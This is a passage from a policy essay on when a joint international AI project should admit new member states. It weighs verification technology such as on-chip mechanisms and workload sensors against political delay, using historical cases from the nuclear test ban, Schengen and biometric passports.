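Officials also misdescribed the remaining uncertainty in yield estimates. They put it at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons while appearing to comply. But a government planning to cheat could not control the error, and a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured above 600.

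Combining several kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the uncertainty. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, then:

Combined factor = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

With K = 2, two methods give a factor of 1.6 and three give 1.5. Calibration would also have helped, and the treaty provided for it. On ratification, each side would give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area. The United States would not ratify because the measurements were uncertain, which delayed the data that would have removed some of the uncertainty. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988.

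A joint AI project could have the same problem. Sensors that recognise hidden training need reference recordings of permitted work, ideally from the applicant's own clusters. If the applicant gains nothing until the sensors are ready, it has little reason to let inspectors make the recordings.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the blast crushed the cable indicated the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as good. CORRTEX also could not be used to monitor secret tests, because the hole had to be dug before the explosion.

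In December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out the methods together. The Joint Verification Experiment (Reagan Library, 1988) involved an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September. Scientists from each country measured the other's test. According to press reports, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists, measuring from a distance, estimated 140. The CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error, but they showed that an honest country could appear to violate the treaty under the Americans' preferred method. The governments agreed on new inspection rules in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

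Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle was Washington's wish to keep testing. They cite Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote that some colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent discussing the system delayed a complete ban. In 1987, the White House also rejected a proposal for 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. Their account was not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had put its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site.

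Other sources treat the technical problem as more serious. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) cites Soviet violations and the lack of verification guarantees as problems. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, judges remote seismic estimates too inaccurate for effective verification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how weapons scientists helped diplomats resolve a disagreement over procedures.

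The uncertainty explains only part of the 16-year delay. President Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete ban instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, so four of those years had little to do with accuracy. Once both governments wanted an answer, they carried out the first joint explosion only eight months after the summit.

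This case is the closest to checking a cap on training runs, because in both a government has to estimate from indirect signals whether a rival has exceeded a numerical limit. But seismometers around the world can register a large nuclear test, whereas a hidden training run may produce no signal outside the building. Cooperation on AI is also at a much earlier stage. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the AI dialogue between the United States and China has no verification mechanism.

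### A monitoring network without a treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. States began signing it on 24 September 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. Nine of these ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia signed and ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

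The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty contains a readiness condition of sorts, since its verification system must be able to do its job by the day the treaty enters into force. Engineers have largely met this condition, completing about nine-tenths of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The network monitors the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and samples the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. Signatories already receive the data, but none can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

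Doubt about verification was still one of the main objections when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents also doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them. American officials had given the same two reasons for resisting a complete ban in 1974, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Senators had less than two weeks' notice of the 1999 debate, which left little time to settle technical questions. Hafemeister, drawing on experience with ratifying three earlier arms treaties, concludes that raising such questions early makes them much less political.

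In 2012, a committee of the US National Academies found that monitoring for nuclear tests had improved substantially, but the Senate has not voted on the test ban treaty again. Some technical doubts are legitimate, because the monitoring network could miss a very small explosion, or a somewhat larger one that a state muffled in an underground cavity. But better seismometers would not persuade India, which refused to sign the treaty in 1996 partly because the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for giving up their own weapons. The Soviet Union had made much the same complaint fifty years earlier.

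The case is useful as a model for AI mainly because of its voting rule. If a joint project required every founder to approve each admission, any founder could block an applicant even after the verification tool worked, just as any of 44 governments can block this treaty. The case is a weaker guide to the harm from waiting, because most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s without a treaty in force and so got much of the benefit anyway. An applicant waiting for computing power would get no comparable benefit in the meantime.

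### Bulgaria and Romania at the border

The Schengen area is a group of European countries that have abolished routine checks at their shared borders. Bulgaria and Romania joined the European Union in 2007, but under their accession terms they could join Schengen only after experts had verified that each country met the technical requirements and every existing member had then agreed. The requirements covered border surveillance, visas, police cooperation, data protection and use of a shared police database.

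EU ministers accepted in June 2011 that both countries had met the technical requirements. Three months later, the Netherlands and Finland blocked their admission, citing corruption and organised crime. The Dutch immigration minister, Gerd Leers, compared the border to a door with excellent locks and somebody standing in it who lets everyone through. His government wanted two favourable reports in a row from a separate EU scheme that monitored courts and corruption.

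Expert missions in autumn 2022 again found Bulgaria and Romania compliant with the Schengen rules. But that December, Austria blocked both countries from joining because of irregular migration, and the Netherlands still objected to Bulgaria. The members eventually admitted them in stages, ending checks at airports and seaports on 31 March 2024. Checks at land borders ended on 1 January 2025, after Austria had secured extra guards for the border between Bulgaria and Turkey.

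Technology did not cause this delay, and the objectors mostly did not claim that it had. The Dutch argument was reasonable in itself, since a guard who takes bribes can defeat any scanner. But if corruption mattered that much, the technical evaluation should have covered it, so that the applicants could see what standard they had to reach. Instead, they passed the published test and then faced objections about corruption and, later, migration. Different governments raised these objections, so each may have been sincere, but the applicants could not know when they would have done enough.

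Late technology threatened to delay an earlier Schengen enlargement. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 needed access to the police database, which engineers had designed for no more than 18 countries. A replacement was due in 2007 but did not start operating until April 2013. Portugal offered a modified version of the old system as a stopgap, and nine countries entered Schengen in December 2007. Without the stopgap, they might have waited more than five years longer.

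Schengen is very close in form to an AI project with accession tiers. Applicants took on obligations, experts inspected them, and members granted some privileges before others. Bulgaria and Romania could use most of the police database from 2010, long before their citizens could drive across the border without stopping. The stakes differ, however, because a Schengen government that regrets an admission can temporarily bring back border checks, and Bulgaria could not have built a rival Schengen.

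### Passports with chips

In May 2002, citizens of 28 countries could visit the United States without a visa. That month, Congress passed a law requiring their passports, if issued from 26 October 2004, to include a biometric identifier, a physical feature such as a face or fingerprint that a machine can compare with the traveller. Congress set this date before the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency responsible for passport standards, had decided which feature to use. In May 2003, the agency chose a facial image stored on a chip readable without contact.

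That left governments about 17 months to settle the details, find suppliers and redesign their passports. Most could not do it in time, and the United States did not have its own chip readers ready either. The Bush administration asked Congress for about two more years, and Congress granted one.

In June 2005, the Department of Homeland Security split the requirement into two stages. Passports issued from 26 October 2005 would need a digital photograph, and those issued from 26 October 2006 would need the chip. Nearly all the countries met the second deadline. Travellers could keep using older machine-readable passports, and the United States did not require every visa-free visitor to have a passport with a chip until April 2016.

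Visa-free travel continued throughout. From the end of September 2004, border officers photographed and fingerprinted visa-free visitors on arrival, which partly made up for the missing check. The government did enforce the easier photograph rule. France and Italy missed the 2005 deadline, so their citizens with newly issued passports that lacked digital photographs needed visas.

The technology really was late in this case, and there is little sign that anyone used the delay as an excuse. The United States had good reason to extend the original deadline, because keeping it would have sent millions of extra visa applications to American consulates. It also worked on the technical problem, testing chip passports with Australia and New Zealand in 2005.

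The nearest equivalent in a joint AI project is hosted access, which the project can also refuse at any time. The biometric passport case is a weaker guide to handling chips or weights in a member's own territory. The passports had to stop forgers and impostors, while the governments that issued them were friendly and wanted the system to work.

### Telling technical delays from political ones

In these cases, unfinished technology caused delays of a few years. Chip passports were two years late and the new Schengen database about six. The longest waits had other causes. Bulgaria and Romania spent 13 years outside Schengen after passing their evaluation, and the comprehensive test ban is still not in force 27 years after the US Senate rejected it. AI verification may take longer than any of these technologies did, especially if it has to withstand tampering by a state with physical access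 to the chips. But a founder that blames the technology for a ten-year wait should be able to name a specific unsolved problem.

One test of such a claim is what the founder does about the missing evidence. A government that wants an answer pays for experiments and lets outsiders check the results, as the United States did with passports. The Reagan White House, by contrast, turned down seismic stations that would have supplied the data it said it lacked. In an AI project, a similar warning sign would be a founder that called workload sensors unproven but would not let a red team attack them on its own clusters.

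Another clue is whom the delay hurts. American consulates would have suffered if visa-free travel had stopped, and Congress moved the deadline. Bulgarian lorry drivers had to queue at the border, which barely harmed the governments keeping them there. Most founders of a joint AI project would be more like those governments, since an excluded applicant would lose more than they would. Chip companies would be an exception because they would lose sales.

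The founders might still reasonably refuse, on political grounds, to give frontier weights to a rival, however good the inspections are. If so, a clause promising the weights once some device is ready would mislead the applicant, which might accept limits on its own AI programme in return for weights it would never get.

In both cases where the wait ended in access, a government could quickly withdraw the privilege. Border officers can turn a traveller away, and Schengen members can restore border checks. In the one case that involved irreversible transfers of dangerous knowledge, no transfer took place. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that readiness conditions are more likely to work for computing time than for model weights.

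## Whether waiting for the technology would stall accession

An applicant would have to wait for engineers to build a verification tool and then for owners to install it on enough chips to matter. The founders could prolong the wait by refusing to accept that the tool was ready.

### Published timelines

For functions built into new chips, Ansari relies on a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues. They expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop the functions and another four years to deploy them widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

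Adding hardware to existing chips could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG, the sealed processor that checks a chip's work, in under two years, with installation to follow. Harack and colleagues say that, if states make a serious effort, verifying compliance with rules on what data centres compute is possible "within a few years". One scheme they describe needs narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and a trusted cluster that both sides have verified.

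The table shows what these estimates would mean if work began in January 2027.

| Technology | Ready to install | In wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built into new chips | Mid-2028 to early 2031 | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips | By the end of 2028 | Later, depending on how fast owners install it |
| Verification hardware in data centres | Before 2030 | About 2030, if "a few years" means three |

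The estimates count from when work begins, so a later start means a later finish. Scher and Thiergart published theirs in November 2024, and on that estimate a project that began that month would have finished by now. But in April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had manufactured FlexHEG, and still relied on the 2024 estimate for on-chip mechanisms. If work kept being postponed, a founder could truthfully tell applicants "under two years" every year for a decade. Applicants would learn more by asking who is doing the work and who is paying for it.

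AI may advance too quickly for an eight-year wait. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower frontier development, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. These appeals give no dates, but the people who made them would have had less reason to do so if they had expected little to change for eight years.

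Algorithms would also improve during the wait, making verification harder. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP after five and a half years, which 1,000 H100s could do in a week. After eight years, the same chips could do it in under 11 hours. Everyone would have better models by then, and perhaps better defences, so a model as capable as today's frontier might not be the main concern. But a tool designed to detect training runs that use thousands of chips for months would be too coarse to detect one that uses 1,000 chips for a week.

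### How fast new chips would replace old ones

Aarne and colleagues' four years of deployment reflect the fact that old chips don't disappear when new ones arrive. Suppose the world has an amount C of AI computing power on the day every new chip starts to carry the mechanism. If the total grows g-fold a year and nobody scraps anything, it reaches C × g^t after t years. The old chips still provide C, so:

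Covered share = (C × g^t − C) ÷ (C × g^t) = 1 − g^(−t)

The result depends heavily on g. Ansari cites a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year, in the computing used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's Josh You found roughly the same growth in Anthropic's spending on computing. Both figures probably overstate growth in the world's stock of chips, because developers can enlarge a training run by using more of the chips they already have, and Anthropic has been growing faster than most companies. Threefold growth is a reasonable guess, and the table also shows results for slower and faster growth.

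| Years after the switch | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| 4 | 94% | 99% | 99.6% |

At threefold annual growth, coverage would reach 89% in two years, but only because the total number of chips grows. There would be as many uncovered chips as on the first day, and they could still train models.

A state might have 100,000 H100s when the switch happens and the equivalent of 900,000 two years later, with the mechanism on 89% of its computing power. The original 100,000, which lack the mechanism, could still do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, those old chips could also achieve as much as 900,000 could have with the old methods.

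Waiting for the old chips to break would not help much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a fleet with an annual replacement rate of 0.45%. At that rate, 98% of the chips would still be running after four years. Commercial owners would retire many of them sooner to save electricity, but a state planning a secret training run could buy the retired chips cheaply.

A project could offer new chips in exchange for old ones. If the old stock has computing power C and the total grows by a factor of g each year, the first year adds C × (g − 1). Replacing the old stock takes C, so the exchange would use 1 ÷ (g − 1) of that year's supply, which is half at threefold growth and all of it at twofold growth. That is a large share, but the exchange would remove the old chips instead of only reducing their percentage of the total. Inspectors would have to watch the old chips being destroyed.

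The formula also assumes that every new chip carries the mechanism. If only a share s of new computing power has it, coverage cannot exceed s, however long everyone waits. A country that made half of its new chips at home, without the mechanism, would stay below 50% coverage. A state that knew the date of the switch could also stockpile ordinary chips beforehand.

The long rollout, however, matters mainly for states with large existing stocks of chips, above all the United States and China. Many applicants could avoid most of it. A medium-sized country with few chips could receive all its new ones from the project, with the mechanism already inside, while inspectors monitored the few it had before. Its wait could end soon after development finished.

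### Founders who benefit from delay

Some delays would continue after the tool worked. If the founders judged readiness themselves, they might delay accession to keep their privileges exclusive, and they could do so without lying. Reasonable engineers can disagree about whether a tool should catch 80% or 95% of attempts, and a founder that preferred to wait could always side with the stricter engineers.

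Independent certification takes the technical judgement away from the founders, but helps little if every founder can still veto the admission. Suppose each of nine founders has a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that all nine agree is 0.9^9, or 39%. If six votes out of nine were enough, the chance of admission would be 99%. Real founders would influence one another, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how a unanimity rule can make refusal likely even when each founder is unlikely to object. Bulgaria and Romania passed their technical evaluation for the Schengen area, then waited years to join because admission required unanimity.

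Majority voting creates a security risk, because the founder that loses the vote may have the best intelligence about the applicant. The project could let any single founder postpone an admission once, for six months, to give that founder time to produce its evidence. A founder unwilling to reveal its sources would then have to accept the result of the vote.

Joint trials address the same problem by letting the applicant see the test for itself. But the applicant also learns how the tool fails. Its engineers might spend a year attacking a sensor, and their government could then exploit the weak points they found. The project could change some settings after the trial, but it would then be relying on a version the applicant had not tested.

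The hardware need not be an obstacle to a trial with China. Amodo is building a pilot that monitors network traffic and re-runs declared work on a rack of H200s. The H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Chinese and American engineers could therefore test such a system together by attacking it, without giving China a better chip than it could already buy. They could use a model that anyone can download, so neither side would expose its own.

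### A standard that keeps rising

A tool can also stay unready without anyone acting in bad faith. Attackers learn, and better algorithms shrink the training run that inspectors have to catch. Suppose a tool can now rule out hidden runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the project needs it to rule out runs of 10^25. The tool must become G = 10 times as sensitive. If engineers make it b times as sensitive each year while the standard becomes a times as strict, then:

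Wait in years = ln G ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

| Yearly improvement in the tool | Wait if the standard is fixed | Wait if the standard triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | Never ends |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | Never ends |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 1.9 years |

In the first two rows, engineers improve the tool steadily every year, but the applicant is never admitted. Progress reports would show this problem only if they tracked changes in the standard as well as in the tool.

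The project can solve this by keeping the standard unchanged until a stated review date. An applicant that met it before then would receive the privilege, even if the project meant to tighten the standard later. The drawback is that the project would admit the applicant on an outdated test. In the third row, the wait falls from 4.5 years to 1.4. During those 1.4 years, the smallest run that inspectors ought to be able to detect falls from 10^25 FLOP to about 2 × 10^24, and the project would be accepting that runs between those sizes might go undetected. It could offset part of this risk by sending fewer chips.

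A review date also needs a default outcome in case the founders find the verification tool unready. Without one, the applicant would simply be refused again. If the default were inspections, the applicant would instead receive a smaller number of chips, monitored by resident inspectors, an arrangement that does not depend on another unfinished tool.

Inspectors are a weaker safeguard than good sensors would be, because they can't see what the chips compute and the host can expel them. They could also spy on the applicant, or the applicant could recruit them to work against the founders. For a few thousand chips at one site, the founders could probably accept these risks. Inspections would not work as a fallback for protecting model weights, because inspectors on site would not notice someone copying the weights out over the network.

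### Research that nobody has to fund

Most verification tools bring their makers little revenue, so a lack of funding may prolong the wait. AI companies could afford the work, but in July their leaders asked the government for support. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, expects that key groups may not engage with ideas for pacing AI until the American or Chinese government treats the subject as a priority, or at least a possibility. If companies and governments wait for each other to act, the tools will not be built.

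In a joint project, the founders would control both the budget for verification research and the admission of new members, which depends on that research. A founder could keep an applicant out by underfunding the research, without voting against admission. The project could prevent this by requiring each member to pay a fixed share of its contribution into a verification fund. A member that fell behind on its payments would lose its vote on whether the technology is ready.

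The sums need not be large. A project that spent €1 billion a year and set aside 2% would have €40 million after two years, which is in line with the most optimistic estimates from experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. If the experts who called the hardware impossible are right, the fund would produce only a clearer reason for refusal, but that would still help an applicant decide whether to go on waiting.

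Verification research would also compete with the project's own security for engineers. Few engineers can build an enclosure that resists a government, and the project needs the same people to protect its weights. Publishing their designs would let applicants check the work but would also help attackers. If the fund kept everything secret, applicants would again have to trust the founders' word.

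### Applicants that stop waiting

An excluded state can use the wait to build its own chips. Ansari warns that hardware-based governance depends on a few companies dominating chip manufacture, and that their dominance may last about as long as the technology takes to develop and install. If the project waited too long, the applicant might no longer need the chips the mechanism was built for.

People disagree about how close this is. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's export policy, so he had reason to stress the American lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers with poor access to hardware learn to do more with less. Its main example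 is DeepSeek, which released a strong model much more cheaply than its American competitors. The article also accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, so exclusion has an effect even though it encourages adaptation.

Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal. They are writing about an agreement to slow down, but their point about second place applies with more force to a joint project, where the treaty itself would put China second. If American companies held the best models while China waited at a lower tier for verification technology with no completion date, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the wait was meant to be permanent.

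A completion date would remove only part of this objection. In Forethought's design, the United States has 52% of the votes and all later members together have at most 23%, so China would still have far fewer votes than the United States if it joined once the tool was ready. Either China would need a larger share from the start, which the other founders might refuse, or the project would have to offer it something short of membership, such as reciprocal limits with mutual inspections.

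Threats also work less well over time. Throttling works only while China needs American chips, and the threat of it gives China another reason to end that dependence. A founder that plans to use this leverage should therefore offer terms while it still has it. If the project waits for perfect verification, the leverage could be gone by the time the technology is ready.

For other applicants, provisional tiers could make the wait tolerable. The project would immediately grant a limited privilege that expired unless members renewed it. A country might receive hosted access and 5,000 chips for two years, with inspections, while engineers finished the sensors that would allow more. The arrangement would give the country something to lose by leaving and show that the project meant to admit it.

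The chips are the riskiest part of this offer. Today, 5,000 H100s would need 19 months to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over six months if they started a year from now, and in about two months if they started in two years. The project could review the number of chips at each renewal, but taking back chips already in the country is much harder than declining to send more. It would be safer to lend machine time first and install chips only when the research had a realistic end date.

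A provisional member would worry that the provisional tier might become permanent. The founders would get its promise not to train frontier models and give little in return. A fair clause would release the member from some of its obligations if the founders had not decided on full access by the review date. This would also weaken security, because a released state could resume its own AI programme. But a state that had waited in vain might well do so anyway, and with the clause the founders would at least have notice.

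### The case for making applicants wait

The strongest reason to wait is that the founders can grant a privilege later but may be unable to reverse one they have already granted. If they exclude an honest state in 2027, they can still admit it in 2028, but better sensors in 2028 will not recover training methods they gave a dishonest state the year before. Granting early access on weak checks would also lead the next applicant to ask for the same terms.

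The earlier expected-loss model shows roughly when waiting is worthwhile. In the example with a 10% chance of cheating and 100 units of possible harm, half of it recoverable, a tool that raised the chance of timely detection from 20% to 80% cut the expected loss from 9 units to 6. If the tool is five years away, waiting for that saving of 3 units is worthwhile only if the founders lose less than 0.6 units a year by excluding the applicant. If it is two years away, the limit rises to 1.5 units a year.

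An annual loss of 0.6 is small compared with a possible harm of 100. If cheating might lead to a catastrophe, the benefits of adding a member would have to be very large to justify hurrying. However, the founders hardly need the better tool's protection against a friendly country with only a 1% chance of cheating. The saving from the tool falls to 0.3, so a five-year wait is worthwhile only if the loss from excluding the country is less than 0.06 a year.

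The argument for waiting is weaker if delay also has effects that cannot be undone. A state that has spent five years building chip factories will not close them when the project admits it. Its engineers will keep what they have learned, and it may no longer need the founders' chips. Excluding it could then produce the uncontrolled frontier programme that the founders hoped to prevent.

The worse mistake therefore depends on what the applicant could do alone. A country with no frontier developer and no prospect of making advanced chips has little choice but to wait, so delay does the founders little harm, though it may be unfair. China has both frontier developers and a growing chip industry, so its cheating would do the most harm and its exclusion is the most likely to backfire. No readiness test, strict or lenient, removes both risks, so the founders should begin with privileges they can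 withdraw.

### Technology or politics

The AI dialogue between the United States and China offers some evidence about which is the tighter limit. It began as part of trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry counted the September 2026 round in New York as the first AI dialogue, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In that round, on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents, but chip export controls stayed out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

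The two governments agreed to the proposal during President Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. They would set up a channel for reporting incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Before the leaders met again, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covered his speech, also reported that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

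Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed a human should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Chinese account of the meeting that does not mention verification. At the wider summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

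Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November, so the Shenzhen meeting is the main public result of that round. Two days before the meeting, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

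For now, politics seems to be a bigger obstacle between these two governments than technology. If technology were the main obstacle, they would presumably be using the methods that need none. They could exchange lists of large data centres, let inspectors count chips at one site on each side, or start a joint trial on H200s. The results they announced included none of these, and an incident channel needs little more than a telephone line and people to answer it.

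The evidence is incomplete because officials may have discussed more in private than they announced. The dialogue is only months old and was never meant to negotiate a joint project. Exchanging testing methods could later help the two sides agree on which tests a model must pass. Shih and colleagues' paper on verification, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, shows that researchers from both countries are already working on the harder questions.

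Politics and technology also affect each other. Harack and colleagues argue that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on their ability to verify it, and Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could help bring an agreement about. A president who wanted a deal would find it easier to defend one that inspectors could check. But governments also decide how much to spend on verification, so a lack of technology can result from a political choice made several years earlier.

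Friendlier applicants, such as Canada or a medium-sized country that already works with the founders, could begin with hosted access and inspections as soon as the founders agreed. The limits of the technology would delay them later, when they asked for a large connected cluster or for sealed use of frontier weights. The founders could spend money to shorten this wait, but they could not eliminate it.

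The political limit could also disappear much faster than the technical one. A serious AI accident might persuade Washington and Beijing to accept inspectors within weeks, but it would not produce a tested enclosure or a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart list both among the work that developers need to start early, along with tracking existing chips and securing model weights. Governments that do not intend to share anything today therefore still have a reason to fund the research, because if they change their minds in a crisis, they will have only the technology that is finished by then.
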